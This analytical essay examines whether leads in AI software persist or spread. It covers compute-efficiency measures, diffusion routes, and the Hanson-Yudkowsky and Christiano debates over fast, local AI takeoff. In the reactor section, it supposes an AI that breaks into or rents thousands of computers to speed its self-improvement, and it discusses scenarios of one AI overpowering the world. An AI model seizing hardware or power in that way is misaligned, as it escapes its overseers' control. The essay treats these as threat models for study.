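# Whether advantages in AI software last or spread through shared tools

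## What counts as an advantage in AI software, and how it can spread

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) write their training code in the same open-source frameworks, read the same papers and hire engineers from one another, so an improvement made at one company can spread to all of them. This spread, called diffusion, can happen through sharing, sale, copying or rediscovery, and it can erase a developer's advantage, or lead. A developer has an advantage when it can do something, at a given cost and date, that its rivals cannot yet do.

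In blog posts from late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how large such a lead can grow. The disagreement continues, although AI technology is no longer what they had in mind. If leads stay small, several companies and countries will reach any given ability at about the same time, and none of them can dictate how the world uses it. If one project can pull far ahead, its owners can act in ways that nobody else can. The size of the lead also determines how long a society has to prepare. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) emphasise the time between when a leading developer discovers a dangerous capability and when less responsible actors acquire it, because defences have to be ready within that time.

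### What a developer needs

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. A frontier developer, a company whose models are among the most capable of their time, needs several things to train a model well, and some are much easier for another team to get than others.

Frameworks and libraries spread easily. PyTorch, which began at Meta, handles the mathematics of training and is free to download. But large developers write their own code to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at once, and a newcomer usually has to do the same.

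Architecture (the arrangement of a model's computations) and training methods are nearly as easy to obtain once somebody publishes them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique used in Falcon, PaLM and StarCoder, which come from three different organisations. Unpublished methods are much harder to obtain, and they have become more common. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but Pilz and colleagues point out that its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this information.

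Training data varies in quality and cost. Any team can collect public web text, although Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, lists the shrinking supply of open data as one of the things that have held back fully open research. Carefully filtered text, machine-written examples and training environments (practice tasks on which software scores the model's attempts) are expensive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data in the billions of dollars. A rich rival can buy from the same vendors, but it cannot see which mixture worked. Data may matter more than methods. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI finds that plausible but is not convinced that the numbers support it.

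Access to a model's trained weights is close to all or nothing. If the developer releases them, the model is "open-weight" and anyone can download and run it. Otherwise, an outsider would have to steal them. A team that has the weights can use and adapt the model without learning how to make the next one.

Chips are for sale, but the quantities needed are daunting, and American export controls prevent Chinese buyers from purchasing some of them. Some frontier developers also design their own chips. A company can gain staff know-how if it can hire the people who have it.

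Some improvements may not transfer even to a rival who learns of them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* lists innovations specific to a firm's combination of models, hardware and scaffolding among the things the firm may keep from spreading. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps.

### Measuring a lead in compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A standard estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and by six. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, this comes to roughly 8 × 10²³ operations.

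Better software gets more out of the same number of operations, so researchers also use the term "effective compute" for training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Raw compute grew by a factor of 300,000, and efficiency accounts for the remaining factor of 25.

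The compute factor measures the difference between two teams by how many times more compute the less efficient team needs for the same result. A method that halves the compute needed has a factor of 2. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that a factor of 2 lets a developer get for $5 million the coding performance that used to cost $10 million. He says every frontier company regularly finds such gains, often about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. If these gains multiply, four gains of 1.2 are about equal to one of 2.

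A method's factor can vary with the amount of compute used. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define it as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with compute *C*. When they compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, the factor was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. So a small team may lose little by lacking a method that a frontier developer needs. The team may also test the method with little compute, see almost no benefit and drop it.

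Outsiders rarely know a company's methods, but they can estimate its factor from results. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models from 2022 to 2025 and related each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to four things:

log-odds of the score = constant + *β* · log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

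The period effect captures shared algorithmic progress, meaning gains that reach the whole field over time. The developer effect captures developer-specific efficiency, the "secret sauce" of the title. Raising 10 to the power of an effect divided by *β* converts that effect into a compute factor. With a *β* of 0.789 and an effect of 0.692 for the latest period, models from late 2024 and early 2025 were about 7.5 times as efficient as those from two years earlier. By the same calculation, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has a factor of 2.3 over small developers, and Microsoft has a factor of about 60.

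The factor of sixty may overstate the software advantage. Microsoft's Phi models were trained largely on synthetic text written by other models. The usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used by the larger model that wrote the text, so some of the apparent software advantage may come from that compute. Any such factor also depends on the test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that effective compute cannot be calculated until someone chooses a performance measure. A company can be far ahead on mathematics and only level with its rivals on everything else.

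### Lag and capability gap

People state a lead in months more often than as a capability gap. A rival's lag is the time it needs to match a level the leader has already reached. If the rival's best model today equals the leader's best model from six months ago, the lag is six months. The capability gap is the difference in ability between their best models on the same date.

When progress accelerates, a developer that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in ability. Suppose ability has a score, and both developers gain one point a month. A rival six months behind trails by 6 points. If the leader speeds up to three points a month and the rival does the same six months later, the rival is still six months behind but now trails by 18 points.

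*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an extreme case in which the leader crosses a capability index from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Because AI increasingly helps with the research, the first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. A three-month lag therefore equals a tenth of the index, on average, during the first half, and half of the index at the end. The inputs come from a scenario, not from measurement, but with any inputs in which progress accelerates, the same lag in time becomes a larger gap in capability.

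Gan also separates the lag from catch-up time, the number of months for which the leader could stop altogether and still be ahead. The follower in the model advances at

*a* + *δG*

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the capability gap and *δ* is the leak rate, the share of the gap that the follower closes in a given time by learning from the leader. As the gap narrows there is less left to learn, and the follower slows down. A lead of six months can therefore take twelve to erase. In the simplest version of the model, with *a* constant, that pair of numbers implies that diffusion supplied about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the moment the leader stopped.

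Compute factors convert only roughly into months of progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a team that lacks a method for halving compute is as efficient as the leader was eight months earlier, provided that the rest of the field's progress reaches it. Epoch AI now guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. A factor of 2 then equals a little under four months of progress, or between two months and a year across the range.

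### What is not a software advantage

A company can lead its field with ordinary software. It may own more chips, have the money to buy more, or have customers who find it hard to leave. Pilz and colleagues describe how a firm might keep its market after its models stop being better than its rivals'. Their example is Google, which in 2023 was building its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office programs. A chip that a company designs for itself and runs at lower cost counts as a hardware advantage.

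A clean test of a software advantage would be to give two teams the same chips and budget on the same date and compare what they produce. Any difference would come from software in the broad sense, meaning methods, data and engineering. Nobody can run that test on real companies, so Mertens and colleagues try to approximate it with a regression.

Even in principle, software advantages can't be neatly separated from compute, because acquiring them takes compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) stresses that researchers have to run experiments to find and check better methods. Small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

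A final training run costs far less than the research needed to work out how to do it, and a team that learns the method from others avoids much of that research cost. DeepSeek is the usual example. The company's paper put the cost of training its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $6 million, and many readers took this as the cost of catching up. Amodei responded that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion, and that developers use the extra chips to work out the ideas behind a model. He runs a competitor, was arguing for tighter export controls, and could not confirm the number of chips, but he was right to separate the two costs.

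### The routes of diffusion

An improvement can leave the team that made it in several ways:

- A developer publishes its code, and others run it, inspect it and build on it.
- Researchers describe a method in a paper, and other teams rebuild it from the description.
- A supplier sells the same data, coding assistant or cloud service to competing developers.
- Employees change companies and take what they know with them.
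- A developer releases a model's weights, which it cannot afterwards call back.
- A rival collects a model's outputs and trains its own model on them, a technique called distillation.
- Another team finds the same improvement independently.
- A competitor or a state steals code, weights or documents.

When one route for spreading software advantages is closed, others remain. Pilz and colleagues judged in 2023 that, after frontier developers stopped publishing, efficiency gains had come to spread mainly through employees switching companies. Independent rediscovery is even harder to prevent. Amodei expected American companies to match DeepSeek's savings soon without copying, because they were on the same cost curve. The law doesn't help much to prevent rediscovery either. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that information that is already known or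 readily ascertainable cannot be a trade secret.

The routes also differ in what they transfer. Someone who changes jobs brings knowledge of failed experiments, which papers seldom report. Distillation transfers abilities without the method that produced them, sometimes with very little compute. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of BERT, the model it learned from, for 3 percent of the compute. But a developer that relies on distillation needs someone else to build the stronger model first.

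### Three positions

Hanson holds that leaked information and shared standards let competitors copy whoever is best, so no team stays far ahead for long. Yudkowsky expects an AI that improves itself to keep its gains and leave everyone else behind, through what he calls "a fast, local increase in capability". Pilz and colleagues accept that methods spread, but argue that the developers with the most compute can stay ahead because each improvement that helps their competitors helps them too.

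## The case that shared standards and leaks keep any team from pulling far ahead

Robin Hanson opened the 2008 debate by asking his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool. The company has picked out a set of tools that help improve one another. Tool A helps engineers improve tool B, B helps with C, and C helps with A. UberTool wants millions to improve the whole set over many rounds. It may sell some minor patents along the way, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will reveal itself only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

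He thought these loops contribute to economic growth, but that a burst of mutual improvement usually runs out quickly. He counted at most three bursts that had ever changed the world economy's growth rate by much, and later named them as the transitions to humans, farming and industry.

### Engelbart's head start

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for intellectual work. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The team spent years using its own tools to build better ones, but in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Its ideas remained influential long afterward, but the team never displaced anyone else.

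Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software.

Engelbart is an imperfect stand-in for UberTool because he showed his work in public. His story is evidence about whether a head start in tools makes a team much more productive, but it is little evidence about whether a team can keep that head start to itself. Even the evidence on productivity is unclear, because he lost his funding and nobody knows what another ten years would have brought. Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure differently. He thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, and that this was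 why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

### What separates the best from the second best

Hanson then asked more generally how much better the best product will be than the second best, the average or the worst when several firms compete to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. His post "Friendliness Factors" lists fifteen things that affect the size of these gaps, and most of his argument about AI relies on five of them.

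Information leaks narrow the spread. The more a firm can learn about its competitors' efforts, the more it can copy from whoever is best.

Shared standards also narrow the gap between teams, because they make leaks easier to use. An engineer who hears of another firm's trick can put it straight into her own product if both firms build to the same design. If the designs have little in common, she first has to work out how the trick would apply to hers.

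Interdependence can also limit how far one team pulls ahead, because when firms need inputs from each other, a winner's suppliers gain too. In his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", which he excerpted during the debate, Hanson complained that futurists keep imagining colonies, factories and AI systems that need almost nothing from outside. He granted that small isolated groups grow more capable, but said that groups that trade also improve and remain far ahead of them. Yudkowsky replied that a typical computer does its hard calculations on its own chips rather than sending them to distant specialists. That example fits less well now, since most people who use a large language model send their questions to a data centre. Dependence on suppliers does not always help rivals, though, because a better chip narrows the gap between teams only if its maker sells it to everyone.

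Cumulative advantage, where winning one round helps a firm win the next, makes firms' resources more unequal. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's list of factors but thought this one and the self-improvement he called "recursivity" mattered most. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and he did not see why AI systems would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

Firms also differ more in quality when it depends on a few crucial choices, because a firm that gets them right can be far better than one that gets them wrong. When quality depends on many small choices, most firms get some right and some wrong, so they end up closer together.

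As more firms enter, the best firm's lead over the second best shrinks, but its lead over the average firm grows. A crowded field can therefore have a close race at the top while many firms are far behind. Legal barriers that stop firms from sharing information or standards widen the gaps between them.

How strongly customers respond to quality also matters. Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to this point in a 2011 in-person debate. Yudkowsky recalled an argument by Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the original debate, that whoever sold digital copies of human minds running 10 percent faster would soon control the whole market. Hanson answered that being 10 percent better at one thing is seldom a huge advantage, and that being twice as good often isn't either. Yudkowsky conceded the point in practice, citing a study that found fivefold differences in productivity between factories,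 with the less efficient ones taking ten years to go out of business.

Hanson thought the gap between leaders and the rest had shrunk over the course of history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. Early humans kept their advantage over chimpanzees because useful genes hardly ever cross between species, so the innovation could spread only as humans did. But people could imitate and talk to whoever had a good idea, so the gains from farming and industry were far less lopsided. Hanson asked what barrier would stop innovations from spreading among AI systems in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that systems with different internal designs could hardly trade improvements.

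### The argument as premises

By December 2008 Hanson had narrowed the dispute to the relative importance of content and architecture. By the content of a system he meant its small modular features, and by its architecture the most important and least modular ones. His argument has four premises:

1. AI systems get better mostly by accumulating content, and architecture has only a minor influence.
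2. Developers with real customers mostly build to common standards.
3. Common standards let each developer use content that others have produced.
4. The speed at which content accumulates depends mostly on how much there is already.

If all four hold, the AI sector as a whole might grow very quickly, but it is hard to imagine "one AI project zooming vastly ahead of others", because every project would draw on the same growing stock.

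The fourth premise can also count against the argument. Sharing content speeds up the whole sector, but if developers keep their content private, the one with the largest stock grows fastest and its lead helps it pull further ahead. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise.

Hanson was arguing only against a scenario in which a single AI goes from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He gave that less than a 1 percent chance, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 percent. A company could stay a year ahead of its rivals, or have costs a few times lower, without proving Hanson wrong.

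### Cyc and the value of content

Hanson's confidence in content came partly from Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In the 1980s Lenat had built Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made. Eurisko convinced Lenat that architecture was overrated. He argued that programs learn slowly because they know so little, so people must supply knowledge by hand until the programs can read and learn for themselves. In 1993 he and R. V. Guha described Cyc as a shared resource that many programs could draw on. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible. If knowing a lot matters nearly as much as Lenat thought, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, even if they had to translate it into another format.

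Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string of characters and seeing what it can still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. Cyc might be able to count, but he thought it would contain no knowledge of the real world. Hanson objected that the same treatment would leave a person unable to hold a conversation.

Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Large language models have since made a great deal of progress by roughly that method. Developers train a general-purpose network on enormous amounts of text, which isn't entirely raw, but they don't have to enter common-sense facts by hand.

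Hanson was closer to right about why content matters. When Yudkowsky pressed him, he said that content included not only facts, such as the capital of France, but anything in an architecture that helps a system focus its attention well. He thought an AI would need "to inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and training on human writing is one way to do that. By 2011 he was crediting most successes in AI to cheaper hardware and better integration of many small contributions, and he expected future superintelligent systems to owe their abilities mainly to content and computing power. Yudkowsky had said that a well-designed mind would need less data than a human, and in 2011 he pictured the first working prototype running on a 2-gigahertz processor. Hanson's mistake about Cyc is therefore little evidence that Yudkowsky was right.

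The conclusion about sharing also assumes that one system can take pieces of content from another. A developer could do this with Cyc, for example by copying only its statements about chemistry. A neural network spreads what it has learned across billions of weights, and engineers have no general way to extract the chemistry content and fit it into a differently built network. Developers can instead share training data and methods, the whole trained model, or its answers. A team that receives data or a method still has to pay for a training run before it benefits.

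So Hanson's conclusion can hold even though his prediction about raw data failed, but only in a weaker form. Improvements can still spread, though the recipient has to spend resources to get them and often needs the owner's permission. Beren Millidge's argument that better data explains most algorithmic progress would support Hanson's view that content is important. But frontier developers pay for training data and keep it private, whereas Hanson's argument requires a common pool.

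### Standards help only if something leaks

The premise about common standards has held up best. Hanson observed in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies first appear in a wide variety of styles and then converge on a design that later seems obvious. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail were once real options. As people discover what works, they benefit from using what everybody else uses, which locks in the popular approach, and competitors turn to smaller variations on it. Yudkowsky had pointed to the incompatible designs that researchers proposed at conferences on general AI. Hanson replied that visionaries always disagree like this, and that makers of commercial software try much harder to match standards. Language-model developers have since converged on the transformer and a few frameworks, much as he would have expected.

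But a company can write private code in a public framework. Common standards make a leaked improvement easier to use, but they don't make a company leak it. In 2011 Yudkowsky argued that anybody willing to spend a bit more money can keep secrets, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example. Hanson asked why, in that case, firms don't keep more of them. He said that people in every industry try to keep things secret and fail, so teams don't get that much further ahead of one another. His argument is based on ordinary industries, where a trade secret has limited value, so we can't infer from it how much an AI developer would spend on secrecy if it thought it was close to a decisive advantage.

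A member of the audience objected that one key idea leaks more easily than a vast, interlinked database. If so, competitors will find it hardest to copy the small accumulated improvements that Hanson thinks drive progress. Hanson replied that the speed of any particular leak was not the main issue. If two teams each have thirty insights that the other lacks, either team's overall advantage may be small even before anything leaks.

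### Lumpiness and the twenty insights

That reply works only if no single improvement is worth much more than the rest. Hanson later called this issue lumpiness. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him, describes it as the degree to which AI progress will come from a few big improvements rather than a slow and steady trickle.

A made-up example shows how much lumpiness can matter. Suppose a pool of improvements would together make a system about a thousand times as effective, and each of two teams has an even chance of finding any one of them. If the pool consists of ten improvements that each double effectiveness, the typical gap between the teams (one standard deviation) is a factor of almost 5. If it consists of a thousand improvements of 0.7 percent each, the typical gap is about 17 percent, because most of the lucky finds cancel out. But the calculation assumes that one discovery doesn't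 help a team make the next. If it does, the team that is lucky early goes on to make more discoveries, and the gap grows. This is cumulative advantage again, which Yudkowsky expected from an AI that could improve itself.

Hanson worked through a lumpy case of his own in 2008. Imagine twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and so gives the project just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they multiply effectiveness by

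2²⁰ = 1,048,576,

or about a million. Hanson thought this would be "nowhere near enough" for one project to take over the world. He put the growth required at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings (strictly, twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings). His reasoning was that the world contains roughly 10¹⁰ people, so an AI would have to be about that many times as capable as one person to overpower them all, and it would start out far less capable than one person.

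Yudkowsky rejected the estimate. He expected an AI to reach a critical point after some years of work, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop advanced nanotechnology, which would carry it further. Twenty doublings, a factor of about a million, would have taken an AI to the top of that range but left it far short of Hanson's requirement. The arithmetic doesn't show which of them was right, because they disagreed about how much capability a takeover needs.

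The size of a lead depends on how many of the twenty insights a rival lacks at any moment. If all twenty leak at once, everybody becomes a million times as effective and nobody is ahead. Suppose instead that each insight takes a year to leak. A leader that finds one every six months is always two insights ahead of its rival, and so four times as effective. With leaks just as slow, a leader that finds one every month is twelve ahead and 4,096 times as effective. Hanson accepted the principle in 2011, when he agreed that speeding up one project while holding all other speeds constant makes a local lead more likely.

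He doubted that such a dense run of insights exists. When he looked at AI research, he saw endless rearrangements of a few architectural ideas. He wrote in 2011 that studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that the rarer innovations with wide uses usually need many small ones to support them. Hanson's *How lumpy AI services?* (2019) began with a much older fear of concentration. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few giant firms. Hanson noted that many people found this plausible and still do, and compared it to the common expectation that wars naturally end with one empire ruling the world.

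Big improvements do sometimes happen, but even a very large one gives its inventor no lasting lead if the inventor publishes it. Yudkowsky took the success of DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as strong evidence against Hanson. Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to a single large earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often earthquakes of each size occur, though he allowed that two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence. The transformer is plausibly another big gain, given how much its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. But its inventors at Google published it in 2017, and Google's competitors built their models on it.

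Hanson also described a case in which one group could gain enormously. He expected the first human-level AI to come from scanning human brains and running them as software. If computers became cheap long before anyone could model brain cells well enough, the group that solved this last problem could suddenly run digital workers for far less than human wages, because everything else would already be in place.

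### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, revived the case for gradual change in a 2018 post called "Takeoff Speeds". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his later debate with Yudkowsky about it. World output currently doubles about every 25 years. Christiano predicts that it will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, but he gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff instead.

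His main reason is that whoever can build something impressive today could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, which would already have been valuable. AI companies also compete to make their products useful, so if a trivial change could make a product ten times better, somebody would probably have made it already. A newcomer is therefore unlikely to find a huge gain that everyone else has overlooked. On this view, political and economic competition among many parties shapes the outcome, and no single developer controls it.

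Progress can jump suddenly where competition is weak, as it did in the board game Go. Christiano estimated that AlphaZero was probably about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously invested in the game, and he expects such jumps to become rarer as a technology grows more important and attracts more money.

Yudkowsky replied that some inventions have no useful weaker version. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, rather than a slightly larger copy of the last one that failed, and a country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't. His favourite example was the step from chimpanzees to humans, which involved about the same fourfold increase in neurons as the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees but had far larger consequences. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science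 or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. AI companies, by contrast, are looking for such changes. Yudkowsky partly accepted this but denied that it makes a gradual path likely.

He also doubted that people would notice the weaker versions. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology was ready, so an economy could look much the same until shortly before a drastic change. This objection weakens Christiano's forecast about world output more than his claim about competition. Rival developers can learn from a working system long before it affects economic statistics, if its maker lets them see it.

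However, a developer can have a large lead even when progress is gradual. It could release a slightly better model every few months and still reach each level a year before anyone else. Competition closes such a gap only if other developers can afford to work at the same level. Hanson himself expects a larger gap between first and second place in a race among four companies than in a race among fifty.

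## The case that improvements stay with the system that makes them

Yudkowsky accepted that knowledge usually leaks between groups of people. In 2013 he argued that China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year, and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had already produced. He expected AI to be different. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he predicted that a single AI would at some point take only weeks or even hours to become far more capable than anything else in the world. Most critics doubted the speed, but Hanson doubted that it would happen in one place, so Yudkowsky had to explain why the gains wouldn't spread.

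Yudkowsky began by separating knowledge from the machinery that produces it. People have built up science for centuries with brains that hardly changed, and none of their discoveries has let them redesign those brains. But if a programmer asks an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and the AI finds one that beats its own, it can install the new method and work on the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky called this recursive self-improvement, and he thought nothing in economic history resembled it.

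### Chimpanzees and humans

His main precedent was the split between humans and chimpanzees. "Surprised by Brains" is a dialogue set in the distant past between a Believer, who expects hominids (the human line) to take over the planet, and a Skeptic. The Skeptic appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is worse at everything. Chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genome with hominids, so the Skeptic expects them to be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee can offer in return is worth.

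Yudkowsky guessed that hominid brains improved in a cascade, where each change made the next more likely. Modelling other minds may have helped hominids model their own, which led to language, then politics, then stronger selection for outwitting others. He admitted that nobody can infer this sequence from the fossil record. None of these changes reached the chimpanzees' gene pool, which matters more for the dispute with Hanson. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that hominids would not have pulled far ahead if their improvements had kept spreading to other primates, even if each improvement led to the next.

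Hanson replied that people, unlike species, can copy one another's innovations. He granted that conflicting languages, cultures and standards slow this copying, but told Yudkowsky that everyone was still waiting to hear why AI systems would be different.

They agreed that gains accumulate in one place when they can't spread, but disagreed about whether an AI's improvements would spread more like genes or more like ideas.

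### Why AI systems might be unable to trade

Yudkowsky answered in early December with "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", which starts with what a system has learned. Someone writing a new AI program in 2008 could download examples, such as recorded chess games, but could not buy understanding that another system had learned and add it to the program. Yudkowsky thought transferring understanding would be hard even between two AIs with identical code. If both see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept, until their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". AIs with different designs would have even more trouble. Copying the raw data and letting each system learn for itself is usually easier, and cheaper computing makes this more attractive.

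Yudkowsky also thought a system could alter its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to a system built on different code. He allowed that a new general algorithm for a task many minds perform might be well worth selling, but observed that only a few algorithms in AI catch on widely.

Yudkowsky also expected AIs to start trading algorithms too late for the trade to matter. A buyer has to understand what an algorithm does and how to fit it into its own design. An AI that can do that can already do AI research, and Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to take off at about that point. For trade to matter, many AIs would have to reach this level before any of them took off. Otherwise the leader keeps its improvements and any further ones they make possible, which he compared to compound interest.

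This last step leaves out human engineers, who can read about an improvement and build it into their own company's systems for as long as people do much of the research. The ability to do AI research also comes in degrees. A system might be able to adapt a competitor's method long before it could invent a better one.

The exception for general algorithms is also in tension with Yudkowsky's wider view of progress. He expected a few deep insights to matter most, but he thought these would transfer most easily. If he was right about both, the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its best ideas secret or acting on them before anyone else can.

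Yudkowsky also doubted that AI would arrive as many specialized systems that could match a human only by trading with one another. He compared an AI that equalled people only at biology research to a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers. His view has held up well, since developers now use one general model for many kinds of work. But several general models can exist at once and still gain from the same discovery.

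He thought AIs could leave humanity behind even if they freely traded their improvements with one another. People can't install a better algorithm in their brains, so he thought they would be like a country in which nobody can invest.

### The reactor

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain how self-improvement could suddenly accelerate. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor at the University of Chicago in 1942 by stacking alternating layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. The important number is *k*, the average number of further splits each split causes. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers.

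Below 1, a chain reaction dies out. If each improvement to an AI leads to *k* further improvements of the same size, one initial improvement produces a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*), for *k* below 1.

Yudkowsky's example was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to itself. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 percent faster, and the extra speed lets it find a few more savings on the next pass. It becomes 24 percent faster than the original, then 24.8 percent, and never gets beyond 25 percent. Each gain is 0.2 times the one before, so *k* is 0.2. With a *k* of 0.9, the total would be ten times the first improvement, but the gains would still level off. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko had stalled like this after improving some of its own rules.

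When *k* is above 1, the reaction grows by itself. Fermi's team withdrew the last control rod in stages, and each time the radiation rose and levelled off. After the final withdrawal it kept rising. With *k* at 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, enough for fourteen doublings, or a factor of about 16,000. The reaction would have died out if *k* had been 0.9994.

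Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because an AI cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. It has to keep finding new improvements, so *k* can fall as the easy ones run out. But *k* can also rise if a slowly improving AI rents or breaks into thousands of extra computers, because each later improvement would then apply to much more hardware. An AI that succeeded at this might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

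The speed of growth depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on *k*. In Fermi's reactor, some neutrons appeared only after a delay, which slowed the reaction. Yudkowsky noted that without this delay, the same *k* of 1.0006 can double the output in a tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times as fast. He imagined an AI rewriting its own code in memory, with almost no delay. But many improvements to a language model take effect only when its developer trains a new model. If each improvement leads to two more, the number of new improvements per round grows sixteenfold in four rounds. That takes a year if each round needs a three-month training run, but four hours if each round takes an hour.

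### When a week's lead is decisive

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to fizzle out or to explode. A steady middle course, he argued, would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. The middle looks wider than that in at least one simple model. Let *A* be an AI's ability, and suppose it improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*ᵖ.

If *p* is above 1, ability becomes infinite on a definite date. If *p* equals 1, ability grows exponentially. If *p* is anywhere between 0 and 1, the middle course, ability keeps growing but by a smaller percentage each year. Yudkowsky expected *p* to be high because human progress had been roughly exponential even though human brains stayed the same. He thought progress should speed up further if the researchers' minds improved too.

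The value of *p* also determines how much a head start is worth. Suppose nothing leaks and a rival follows the same path seven days behind. If both double their ability every thirty days, the leader is always about 18 percent ahead, though the absolute gap grows. If *p* is below 1, the percentage lead shrinks.

If *p* is 2, the leader's advantage over its rival is a factor of

1 + 7/*d*,

where *d* is the number of days until the leader's ability would become infinite. Seventy days before that date, the leader is 10 percent ahead. A week before, it is twice as capable as its rival, and a day before, eight times. With one hour left the factor is 169. No real system could become infinitely capable, but the ratio grows enormously well before that point.

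So keeping improvements private makes a short lead decisive only if growth is also faster than exponential. When it is, leaks help a rival only if they are quick, because a rival that copies everything a week late is still a week behind, and the same formula applies to it.

### Yudkowsky's position in 2013

Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), described two extremes and allowed that reality could mix them.

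| | Gains stay in one place | Gains spread |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different for AIs to exchange much | Similar enough to trade code and learned content |
| Research | Leading projects publish little | Academics publish, and AIs sell improvements |
| Number of projects | Few | Many |
| Source of an AI's progress | Mostly its own changes to itself | Mostly the work of others |
| Late in the process | A sudden jump turns a lead of days into a huge one | New abilities appear gradually in many places |

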